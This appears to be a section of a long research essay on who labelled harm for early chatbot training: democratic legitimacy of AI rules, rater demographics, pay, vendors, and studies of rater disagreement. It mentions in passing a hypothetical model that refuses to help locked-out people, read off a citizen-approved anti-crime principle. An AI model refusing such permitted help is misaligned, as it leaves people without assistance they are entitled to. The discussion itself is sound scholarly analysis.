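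Beltoft and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement for publicly run national models, using Denmark as their example. Any citizen could suggest a provision or challenge an existing one, and a committee of developers and randomly selected citizens would decide. If social groups still disagreed about values after informed discussion, the constitution would record both the majority's and the minority's versions, with equal standing. Disagreements about facts or between individuals would not qualify. This would preserve the disputes that the consensus formula filtered out in Anthropic's experiment, but someone would still have to decide how a model should behave when the versions conflict.

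The researchers have tested the plan only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. When developers held half the seats, the process reliably kept harmful provisions out until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. When at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, committees with a quarter or fewer developers typically failed completely, while those with three-quarters developers kept harmful provisions out. But the researchers assumed that every developer was honest. The result nearly follows from that assumption, so it gives people who distrust developers little reassurance. The simulation also assumes that every provision is truly either harmful or not harmful, but there may be no true label where people reasonably disagree about harm.

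### Whether a chatbot needs a mandate

Himmelreich (2023), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation meets no real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing government structures, uses so many resources that it creates injustices, produces its own moral oversights, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics in general, identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken.

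Himmelreich's first objection matters most here, because if nobody needs a mandate to decide what a chatbot refuses, the lack of one is no fault in raters or developers. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, set out what a defender of democracy would have to show. They think the main danger is coercion, since a chatbot that will not help with something gives its user no orders but may restrict what the user can do. The defender must then establish that:

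- a model's rules can really coerce its users;
- this coercion would be unjustified;
- a democratic procedure would justify it;
- rule by experts could not prevent or justify it equally well.

The first point depends on what alternatives people have. If an assistant refuses on moral grounds to order meat, the user can order it through another assistant or go to a shop. Steingrüber and Baum compare this to a supermarket that sells only vegan food. The refusal becomes coercion only if the assistant is the standard way to shop and is very hard to avoid. By this test, the refusals of Anthropic's experimental 2022 models coerced nobody. The argument is stronger if most people rely on a few assistants that all refuse the same things. One remedy would then be to keep differently trained models available instead of holding votes.

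The problem with the third point is that any vote needs rules about who takes part and how to count, and those rules also rest on values that some people reject. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers chose the country, the screening questions and the consensus formula. Real democracies face the same difficulty at their founding, so it cannot be fatal, but it does mean that a public panel gets some of its authority from whoever designed it. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a bare minimum. If developers add rules to make that minimum workable, the added rules lack the public's backing.

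Experts also have ways of dealing with moral uncertainty. One is to weight each moral view by how likely it is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. If an expert gives a 70% chance to a view on which refusing is better by one unit, and a 30% chance to a view on which answering is better by five, answering has the higher weighted score, 1.5 to 0.7. The method is principled, but it depends on the expert's estimates, and people who reject those estimates have little reason to accept the result.

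Schuster and Kilov take the need for legitimacy more seriously, but doubt that votes on training data or principles can meet it. They discuss AI that makes morally controversial decisions across a whole society, such as who gets an organ transplant. People who disagree with such a decision could still accept it if they had good reason to think the system was morally reliable, or if a fair political procedure had produced it. RLHF is not such a procedure, they argue, because raters do not deliberate together, do not know what policy they are voting for, and cannot trace how their choices affected the result.

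Schuster and Kilov extend the criticism to the public constitution. Suppose that citizens debate and adopt a principle against assisting crime, and the trained model then refuses to help people who have locked themselves out. The citizens did not choose this reading of their principle and could not have predicted it. Schuster and Kilov conclude that even a fully democratic choice of principles would not make the model's outputs legitimate.

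Steingrüber and Baum think this view confuses choosing values with putting them into a model. RLHF and constitutional training are techniques for the second, and either can use values chosen by experts or by the public. Steingrüber and Baum are right that a representative panel could supply the comparisons for RLHF. But in experiments by Buyl and colleagues, chatbots trained on raters' choices did not clearly move towards the raters' priorities. Giving a panel authority over the labels achieves little if the finished model does not follow them.

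Voters also cannot predict how officials and courts will apply a law, but most people do not think this makes the law illegitimate. Schuster and Kilov build on this comparison. They propose putting AI under indirect democratic oversight, as with public health officials or car manufacturers, and requiring systems to give reasonable justifications that people can contest. The public would then exercise its authority through the institutions that supervise developers rather than through the rating task. Steingrüber and Baum likewise favour combining expert judgement with public input on selected questions, with safeguards against a market in which every model has the same values.

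## Who the raters were and who hired them

A representative panel needs many members, and someone has to know who they are. The AI companies did not try to recruit such a panel in 2022, and they had only partial information about the people they paid. But they published enough to check whether a crowd produced the labels, as the phrase "wisdom of the crowd" implies.

### How few people did the work

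Anthropic first opened its task to qualified Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of these workers had produced about 80% of the combined helpfulness and harm data.

The red-teaming data came from a larger group of 324 people, but about 50 of them made some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, according to Ganguli and colleagues. That averages more than 600 attacks for each of the 50 and fewer than 30 for each of the rest. The researchers found that these prolific workers had not distorted their main results. But those results concerned how easily people could provoke different models, so they do not show whether the other 274 would have agreed with the 50 about what counts as harm.

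One way to express this concentration is to ask how likely it is that two labels drawn at random came from the same person. If rater *i* produced a share $s_i$ of the data, the effective number of raters is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If 324 people had shared the work equally, N would be 324. If 50 people each made 1.6% of the attacks and the others split the remaining 20%, N would be about 77. For the early data, if 20 people each made 4%, N would be at most 31. The true N is lower in both cases, because the busiest raters surely did not all do the same amount.

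OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If they had split the work equally, each would have ranked answers to about 830 of the prompts used to train the reward model. Google had 116 people judge the safety of LaMDA's replies. Each of the 48,348 replies received three judgements, so each person made about 1,250 judgements on average.

Only one rater judged each of Anthropic's comparisons, so one person who rated many of them could decide several per cent of the dataset alone. A few dozen raters can make a respectable panel if they all judge the same comparisons.

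### What the surveys found

All three companies asked raters to describe themselves. Anthropic sent an anonymous survey to its general workers, who mainly did red teaming, and to the "select" group, who received its priority tasks. Google reported separately on the people who wrote conversations with LaMDA and the people who judged its replies.

| Group | Sample | White | Black | Hispanic or Latino | Asian | College degree or higher | Under 35 |
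|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general workers | 115 replies | 81.7% | 8.7% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 64.3% | 25.2% |
| Anthropic, select workers | 28 replies | 67.9% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 71.4% | 46.4% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT raters | 19 replies | 31.6% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 52.6% Southeast Asian, 5.3% East Asian | 89.5% | 73.7% |
| Google, safety raters | 116 participants | 41% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 77% | 45% |
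| Google, conversation writers | 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers | 62% | 13% | 14% | 22% | 91% | 62% |

Only one of Anthropic's 115 general workers identified as Hispanic, compared with nearly one in five people in the United States. Ganguli and colleagues compared these workers with US Census figures and called white people slightly over-represented, at 79% (81.7% in their own table) against 75.8%. This comparison understates the gap because the Census records Hispanic origin separately from race. Its 75.8% includes many Hispanic people, while each of Anthropic's respondents appears in only one category. Non-Hispanic white people made up about 59% of the US population.

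The difference in education was larger. Ganguli and colleagues reported that 66% of workers had at least a college degree, twice the Census figure of 32.9%.

The select group was younger and somewhat less white, but very small. It included one respondent who identified as Black, one who identified as Hispanic, and nobody aged 55 or over. When a comparison depended on whether a remark would insult Black Americans, a Black rater from this group was unlikely to have made the choice.

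OpenAI's raters were a different population. The company reported that 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which fits 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person from each of seven other countries. Ten of the 19 respondents called themselves Southeast Asian, many more than the four Filipinos, probably because the list of options had no category for South Asians and the Bangladeshis chose the nearest one.

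Google's safety raters were the most varied of the groups based in the United States, although Google's figures count people who chose several ethnicities more than once. The conversation writers, who included Google employees, were whiter and more male, and 44% of them had a graduate or professional degree. So the people who chose the situations LaMDA would face differed demographically from those who judged its behavior.

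None of the three companies published figures on raters' political views, and only Google's tables touch on religion, by listing "Jewish" as an ethnicity. Religion and politics may matter more than age when a rater decides whether a joke about a prophet or an argument about abortion is harmful.

### How far to trust small voluntary surveys

Anthropic's survey of its red-teamers was optional, and 115 of the 324 replied, or about 35%. The white share of the whole group could therefore be anywhere from 29%, if none of the other 209 were white, to 94%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone cannot narrow the range. Applying the survey results to the whole group requires assuming that the people who skipped the survey resembled those who answered it.

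OpenAI's figures are even less reliable. Three of about 40 raters said they were American. The American share would be 8% if none of the raters who gave no nationality were American, and 63% if all of them were. The survey shows that InstructGPT's raters were an international team and that at least four were Bangladeshi, but it doesn't establish that a fifth of the team was.

The survey of Anthropic's select workers is much more reliable, because 28 of about 30 replied. By the same calculation, the white share was between 63% and 70%. Google received replies from 86% of its volunteer conversation writers but gave no response rate for the safety raters.

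Even a survey that everyone answered would count each rater equally, whether they produced 4% of the early data or tried the task once. Anthropic's survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not link the answers to anyone's work, and they note that they therefore could not study how demographics affected the attacks. We know roughly who was in the pool, but not who supplied most of the labels.

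### What each recruitment route selected for

Anthropic required its Mechanical Turk workers to hold the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers who have had their work accepted by many previous clients. The requirement therefore favours people who are experienced, careful and good at working out what a client wants. Selecting for that last skill is odd in a project that asked raters to use their own sense of harm.

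The researchers also limited the task to people in the United States. They had tried the general and international Mechanical Turk populations and thought the data was considerably worse, based on spot-checks, not a systematic study. Their spot-checks usually assessed how well someone wrote, and the conversations were in English, so people who wrote less fluent English were at a disadvantage even if they judged harm well.

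Upwork, the other source, is a marketplace where freelancers advertise their skills and clients hire them for longer jobs. About half of Anthropic's select workers came from Upwork, but only 17 of the 324 red-teamers did.

OpenAI found candidates through Upwork and Scale AI, then used the screening test to check their agreement with its researchers. It could therefore only test people whom those vendors could offer. OpenAI did not report which raters came from which vendor, so outsiders cannot tell whether the large number of Filipino and Bangladeshi raters reflects Scale's workforce, Upwork's, or the results of the test.

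OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it relied on candidates' own reports of what they could judge and selected from records with the names removed. This method can find someone who knows the slurs used against a group, but it is a poor way to find members of that group, since an outsider can be confident of their ability to judge and be mistaken.

The legal obstacle is probably specific to hiring. Pollsters routinely balance their samples by age, gender and region, and Anthropic used a survey company to do the same for its later project on a public constitution. When a laboratory hires raters as workers, picking them by ethnicity may be discrimination under employment law. It could use polling methods if it treated raters as a sample of the public instead, but poll respondents give about an hour of their time rather than months of full-time work.

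Google got its safety raters for LaMDA from an unnamed vendor of US workers. It wrote that it paid special attention to finding "a representative set of voices", but did not explain how the vendor did this. The share of Black raters was about twice the share in the US population, so the group looks more deliberately varied than matched to the population. Google's researchers still thought the raters might not fully reflect LaMDA's users, and hoped to select raters who did in future.

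### Paying by the task or by the hour

Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five red-team conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that people could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork freelancers got a flat $20 an hour.

Only the Mechanical Turk pay scheme rewarded speed. A worker there who finished four sets an hour would earn $30 to $38, while an Upwork freelancer who doubled their pace would still earn $20. The quickest way to finish more sets was to reuse a template and change one word each time, and workers who did this were responding sensibly to the rate Anthropic had set.

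Anthropic's select group had about as many Upwork freelancers as Mechanical Turk workers, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues attribute this to these workers' greater willingness to take on work and to a pay structure that encouraged quick conversations. The average Mechanical Turk worker in the group therefore had four to six times as much influence on the reward model as the average Upwork freelancer, although nobody had judged the Mechanical Turk workers better at recognising harm. Bai and colleagues thought it was easier to get very high-quality conversations by paying for time.

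After raters pointed out that some models took longer to reply, Anthropic raised the pay for those tasks. It also often paid bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems. The red-team instructions told raters that the project was confidential and that they should not share any details.

Surveys of the raters in these projects show little sign that they felt badly treated. Ganguli and colleagues report that red-teamers enjoyed the task and felt they were helping make AI less harmful. Of the 19 people who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed. But in both cases the employer ran the survey, and people who had already left in frustration were unlikely to reply.

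### What vendors decide

The Dutch research organisation SOMO distinguishes two kinds of intermediary: outsourcing companies, which employ workers, and online platforms, where independent contractors are paid for each task only if the client approves the result. Mechanical Turk is one of these platforms. In Anthropic's project it did little beyond supplying workers and handling payment, and the researchers did the rest themselves.

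According to *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), crowdwork platforms offer speed and low cost partly by giving workers minimal context and little or no training. The platforms also score workers. These scores can determine which jobs workers see and how often, so workers sometimes do extra work to protect them. Mechanical Turk has no equivalent system for workers to rate clients. Workers therefore have a reason to label as the client would want, even if the client has said, as Anthropic did, that it wants their own view.

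Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design sensitive tasks for such platforms. They found no shared standard for warning workers about disturbing material. Designers relied on their own assumptions about what would upset people, and often saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data. Anthropic's researchers took more care. They consulted online safety professionals, put a clear warning in the instructions, and let red-teamers choose topics they could tolerate.

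Specialist firms such as Surge AI take over more of the process. Surge later supplied the raters Anthropic used to test models trained on written principles. Sacra's *Surge Displacing Scale in RLHF*, a note for investors, describes a service in which a laboratory specifies the kind of rater it needs, while Surge tracks agreement scores and automatically reassigns weak work. On Surge AI's *Stellar Data*, a marketing page, the Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez compares the process to "launching a job on a cluster", meaning a group of computers. Perez is praising Surge's efficiency, but his comparison also describes a laboratory with much less contact with its raters than Anthropic had over Slack in 2022.

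Scoring raters by agreement can change what the labels record. If ten raters split seven to three in favour of the refusal in the lock-picking case, each person in the majority agrees with six of the nine others (67%), while each person in the minority agrees with only two (22%). If the same three people keep dissenting on similar cases, a vendor that reassigns work from low scorers will remove them, and the client will receive labels that look more unanimous than the original raters were. Anthropic's researchers had rejected agreement as a measure of quality, but a laboratory that buys finished labels may not know that its vendor has used it.

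Two lawsuits concern how much control these firms have over their workers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports a proposed class action in California alleging that Surge misclassifies annotators as independent contractors, depriving them of a minimum wage, overtime and breaks. According to Dzieza's summary of the complaint in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, Surge closely controls how and when people work, and does not pay for the extensive training and testing they must complete before a project. The same law firm had brought a similar case against Scale AI in late 2024. Dzieza had found both problems throughout the industry in an investigation two years earlier. Unpaid tests also discourage people who cannot afford to work for nothing from becoming raters.

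In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. They concern Outlier, a Scale platform where more than 900,000 freelancers produce training data for clients including Meta, OpenAI and Google. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Noyb also objects to repeated identity checks by face video and wants regulators to examine how the platform assigns tasks. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

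These reports describe the industry in 2025 and 2026, so it would be unfair to apply them to the small projects of 2022. But they show that a vendor can decide, without the client, who gets work, what people must do to qualify, how closely to monitor them, and what to pay them. Workers have begun to contest some of these decisions. In January 2026, according to SOMO, staff in the Dublin offices of Covalen, an outsourcing firm that does AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike for union recognition, better pay, and improved leave and redundancy terms. Their demands did not cover the standards they apply in their work.

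Clients often know little about raters' working conditions. Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research* is a first-hand account of buying preference data for the AI company Hugging Face. The team knew it would not have full information about raters' pay and conditions, or control over them. As a form of "damage control", it asked for raters in the United States only, at a higher price. A concern about working conditions, rather than a view about whose values should count, therefore determined which country's sense of harm went into the data. The team also spent many hours negotiating with vendors for permission to publish data it had bought, sometimes without success. A vendor can therefore prevent the public from checking labels that the developer wants to release.

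OpenAI and Anthropic themselves gave raters the instructions about harm for the InstructGPT and HH data, and talked to them directly. Nothing public suggests that a vendor told raters what counted as harm. The vendors affected who was available to hire and on what terms. This influenced the labels, but much less directly than the researchers or the busiest raters did.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for a filter

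The best-known story about the people behind ChatGPT is about workers who did a different job from the raters. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation published in January 2023, reported on people in Kenya who read disturbing text so that OpenAI could make its chatbot less toxic. Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that promotes itself as an "ethical AI" company, employed them.

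OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail, according to the extracts from TIME in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reports that the workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The lowest rate Anthropic paid its red-teamers, for more agreeable work, was at least seven times what the Sama workers earned, though living costs are far lower in Kenya than in California.

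These workers labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for such text. OpenAI confirmed that they had helped to build a tool for tagging problematic content. They were marking whether single passages belonged to a forbidden category, not choosing between two chatbot answers for RLHF. A filter trained on such labels can block or remove text, but it does not teach a model what to write instead.

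The Sama workers tagged passages for a list of categories, so the main decision, what the list contained, had already been made for them. They still had some judgement to exercise, for instance over whether a sober account of a murder trial counts as violence. But they had less room than Anthropic's raters to apply their own idea of harm, and they worked under far worse conditions. The raters whose preferences shaped InstructGPT were different people, hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The Sama workers still belong in the history of ChatGPT's safety, because a filter affects what users can see just as a reward model does.

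## Whether different raters would have judged harm differently

Anthropic's raters were whiter and better educated than the American public, and many of OpenAI's lived in Asia. This skewed the labels only if other people would have answered differently. Since 2023, several teams have given the same material to many raters, recorded who the raters were, and measured how much their answers varied.

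### A hundred raters for one conversation

One of these projects, DICES, reused material from the period. Google researchers sampled LaMDA conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two samples. In the more balanced one, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. They later removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. In the other sample, 173 raters in the United States and India rated 990 conversations. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three per reply for LaMDA itself.

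For each of the 350 conversations, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy in the chatbot's last reply. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The 104 remaining raters called 33% of the replies unsafe and just over 60% safe, and were unsure about the rest.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among white raters, 36% (9 of 25) called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters (16 of 23). Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers picked the conversation to illustrate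 disagreement, so it is not typical.

The example does show how the make-up of a pool can change a verdict. About 64% of the other raters said unsafe. If people of each group answered at the same rates in differently composed pools, the results would be:

| Pool | White | Black | Other | Expected share saying "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES raters | 24% | 22% | 54% | 59% |
| US population, approximately | 59% | 13% | 28% | 48% |
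| Anthropic's general workers | 82% | 9% | 10% | 42% |

Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, which matches the population's proportions. DICES is diverse, and its majority here might not have been the public's. Balanced groups help detect differences between people, but a developer who wants to know what the public thinks has to weight the answers.

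### Race, gender and their combinations

Homan and colleagues analysed both DICES samples together, covering 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and more than 100,000 ratings. They used a multilevel model, which can account for some raters being harsh about everything and some conversations being bad by any standard. Without this, 350 ratings from one harsh woman would count as 350 independent pieces of evidence about women.

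They found that race and gender mattered most in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every race responded to how harmful a conversation was, but South Asian and Indigenous raters responded more strongly, though the Indigenous result rests on ten people. *GRASP* (2023), which measures whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders, found no such pattern in DICES for age or gender alone. Combining categories did reveal differences, with White men agreeing with one another most and Asian women least.

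The largest gap that Aroyo and colleagues report is between crowd raters and Google's in-house safety experts, who write rater guidelines. The experts had labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The researchers had deliberately included many disputed and adversarial conversations, so the rate of disagreement would be lower in ordinary use. But the gap suggests that replacing contractors with a company's own specialists could change more labels than replacing one group of contractors with another.

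In a study of images, experts erred in the other direction. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) showed about 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts to 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. About a quarter of the images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the diverse raters, and the two groups disagreed most about bias and stereotypes. The experts had trained on a specific set of policies, which may have barely covered, for example, a picture that shows every secretary as a glamorous woman.

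The demographic differences in the image study were real but modest. On a scale from 0 to 4, women gave an average harm rating of 1.08 and men 0.85. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen man is about 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The same figure was 0.57 for Black and white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups.

Rastogi and colleagues also asked raters how harmful other people would find each image. On this question, the gap between women and men shrank from 0.23 points to 0.09, and the gap between Black and white raters from 0.43 to 0.20. Changing the question therefore cut the apparent demographic effect by about half or more. This supports Coyne's advice that a developer should decide whether it wants raters' own reactions or their estimate of the community's.

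### Letting a different sample choose the model

A developer may care less about individual labels than about which model those labels lead to. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the national census. Participants talked to several of 21 chatbots about topics they chose, many of them controversial, and rated each reply from "terrible" to "perfect".

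The chatbots' rankings depended on who was rating them. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places when the researchers counted only participants in the United States, and one of Mistral's models rose seven places when they counted only those from Africa. But rankings also differed noticeably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these changes were probably due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of sampling directly by having small groups choose a chatbot for everyone. Each group chose the chatbot its members had rated highest on average, and the researchers calculated how well that choice suited everyone else. They did this many times with representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

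Smaller groups were more likely to pick a chatbot that the population liked less. In the American sample, groups of men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of white people made choices that were at least as good for the population on average as those of representative groups, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

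The result about group size matters for Anthropic's early data because about 20 workers produced 80% of it. A group that small could have steered the model away from what most people want by chance alone, whatever its demographics. PRISM is weaker evidence about harm because its participants rated how much they liked a reply overall. They also wrote their own prompts, so different groups were partly rating different conversations.

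### How much a rater's background explains

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, measured harm more directly. They generated 62,612 requests to a chatbot, graded from innocent to clearly harmful, and chose 150 with an emphasis on borderline cases. The instructions for generating the requests include lock-picking as an example. In the harmless version, a user asks how a pin tumbler lock works. In the middle version, the user asks how to open a basic lock with household items, and in the harmful version, how to pick a house lock quickly and quietly without leaving a trace.

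The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific. Each rated all 150 requests from 0 to 100 according to their own values, imagining that the chatbot would give a helpful and accurate answer. They also completed questionnaires on demographics, moral values, empathy and knowledge of AI.

| What the statistical model knows | Variance in ratings explained |
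|---|---|
| Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| The same traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the request, such as the kind of harm involved | 27.3% |

People who had encountered more abuse online, or who used social media more, tended to give higher harm ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own, but some of them affected how strongly people reacted to particular subjects, such as harm to children. If the education result carries over to Anthropic's highly educated workers, they may have given slightly lower harm ratings than the public would have.

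Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% figure understates the importance of traits, because most of the variation comes from differences between requests, which no rater's traits could explain. That is fair, but even setting aside the 27.3%, traits and their combinations account for only about 9% of the remaining variation. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the coded features are unlikely to capture everything that makes one request worse than another.

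Knowing a person's past ratings is more useful for predicting their other ratings. The researchers showed one person's ratings of 100 requests to GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when the examples showed the group's mean ratings instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning the person's rating habits, such as never going above 80, rather than their values.

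These habits in using rating scales matter when applying the studies to the HH dataset, because Anthropic's raters compared answers instead of grading them. If women rate everything a fifth of a point higher than men, both will still choose the same answer in every pair, and the reward model will learn the same thing from them. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* investigates how demographic groups use rating scales. Groups may use them differently, so a difference in average ratings is not necessarily a difference in values. A different pool of raters would have changed Anthropic's labels only where its members ranked the two answers differently, which the studies of ratings mostly do not measure.

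### Finding out why raters disagree

Two raters can also disagree because one of them has misunderstood the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: mistakes, which call for better training; ambiguous policies, which call for clearer wording; and differences in values, which call for a decision about whose view should count. Asking raters for their reasons is expensive, and people are often wrong about why they decided something, so the researchers, most of them at Apple, infer each rater's reasons from the labels, using what they call Annotator Policy Models.

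The method has four steps:

1. The researchers draw up a list of concepts that describe a conversation without judging it, such as "model: asks a follow-up question".
2. A language model marks which concepts are present in each conversation.
3. An algorithm looks for simple rules that reproduce one rater's labels, such as "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is present". Anything that no rule covers counts as safe.
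4. The researchers fit rules to the experts' labels in the same way and list those that appear in the rater's model but not in the experts'.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a house and the chatbot refuses. One rater might mark the refusal unsafe because the user asked about a crime, while another might mark it safe because the chatbot gave no instructions for one. Raters were asked to judge the chatbot's reply, so the first rater probably misunderstood the task.

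In one check, the researchers had an AI judge label data twice, first told to treat weapons as safe and then told to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. In other tests, the rules matched the labels of five AI judges 71–83% of the time.

In DICES, the researchers found raters who mistakenly judged the user instead of the chatbot. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers class both as ambiguity, because the policy did not cover such replies. To look for differences in values, they fitted rules to demographic groups' majority verdicts. Millennials as a group objected when a chatbot responded warmly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated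 raters, but not those with a high school education or less, called a reply unsafe when it seemed to recommend tea for a cough.

The rules make disagreements much easier to inspect, but people still have to read the rules and sort the disagreements into the three kinds. Disagreement about a chatbot changing the subject counts as an ambiguous case when it is between individuals and as a difference of value when it is between generations, though the raters may have had the same reason both times. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred, and that their models show what raters disagree about but not why.

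The findings have two other limitations. The analysis covers all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for careless work, so some apparent misreadings may be inattention. The three patterns also all concern replies that the experts considered safe and some raters did not, but when the experts and the crowd's majority disagreed in DICES, the experts were usually stricter.

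### Whether quotas would have helped

The evidence suggests that most disagreement is between people within the same demographic group, so a developer probably couldn't fix its rater pool just by hiring the right proportion of each group. In the lynching example, which shows an unusually wide racial gap, two randomly chosen white raters disagree about whether the reply is unsafe 48% of the time (counting "unsure" as not unsafe), compared with 55% for a white and a Black rater.

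Other studies also suggest that raters' group membership is only weakly related to their judgments. In the image study, Black raters agreed with one another only 12% more than with everyone else, and most other broad groups were even less cohesive. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined about 3,000 ratings of social media posts about US elections. It measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and found 0.17 between ideology and labelling a post as hate speech, and 0.07 between party and labelling a post as a conspiracy theory. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that ratings may vary more because of how individuals react to particular items than because of raters' characteristics.

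Some of the variation between individual raters is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So even if demographics explain only a small share of the variation, the rest does not necessarily reflect considered moral views.

Small average effects can also hide large ones on a few subjects. Remarks about lynching may be a tiny part of a dataset, but Black users have most reason to care who judged them. Separate quotas for race, age and gender could still miss the people whose views stand out. In the image study, young Black raters agreed with one another 38% more than with outsiders, which an analysis of young raters as a whole would have hidden. Covering such combinations takes many raters. Rastogi and colleagues had 30 groups, with an average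 of only 21 raters in each. The usual quotas also omit some of the best predictors in PluriHarms, such as experience of online abuse.

Anthropic's use of one rater per comparison would have lost much of the benefit of quotas. A single rater from a pool like Anthropic's would have about a 42% chance of calling the lynching conversation "unsafe", compared with about 48% for one from a representative pool. Either way, the dataset would contain one label and no sign that people disagreed. For contested subjects, a developer would probably learn more by collecting dozens of ratings per item from a varied pool, as Google did for DICES, than by matching its pool to the census and collecting one rating per item.

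### A test of the original data

No published study appears to have given the original HH comparisons to a representative sample of people. The closest is *Value Imprint* (2024), in which five researchers from India, the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan classified 6,501 preferences from the dataset by the human values they express. The researchers agreed closely after long discussions, using a shared list of categories. But they were describing the choices Anthropic's raters had made and did not judge for themselves which answer was more harmful.

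The existing labels can't be reweighted either. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a project that recruits people by demographic group and then reweights their ratings using census data. That requires knowing who gave each rating, and Anthropic's survey of its red-teamers was anonymous. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include such detailed information about raters.

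A new study would need two samples of raters, one representative of the public and one resembling the original pool. Anthropic's researchers had matched its raters' choices only about 63% of the time, so a representative sample could reverse a third of the labels just through ordinary disagreement between any two people. There would be good evidence that the choice of raters had changed what the model learned about harm only if the sample resembling the original pool reversed clearly fewer labels.

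## What was done when raters disagreed

Two people who compare the same answers will sometimes disagree, whatever their backgrounds. Anthropic and OpenAI both measured how often this happened, but they asked different people different questions and reported the results in different units.

| Who | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and their raters | Which of two answers was better | About 63% agreement |
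| InstructGPT's training raters, with one another | How answers to the same prompt compared | 72.6% agreement |
| InstructGPT's unscreened raters, with one another | How answers to the same prompt compared | 77.3% agreement |
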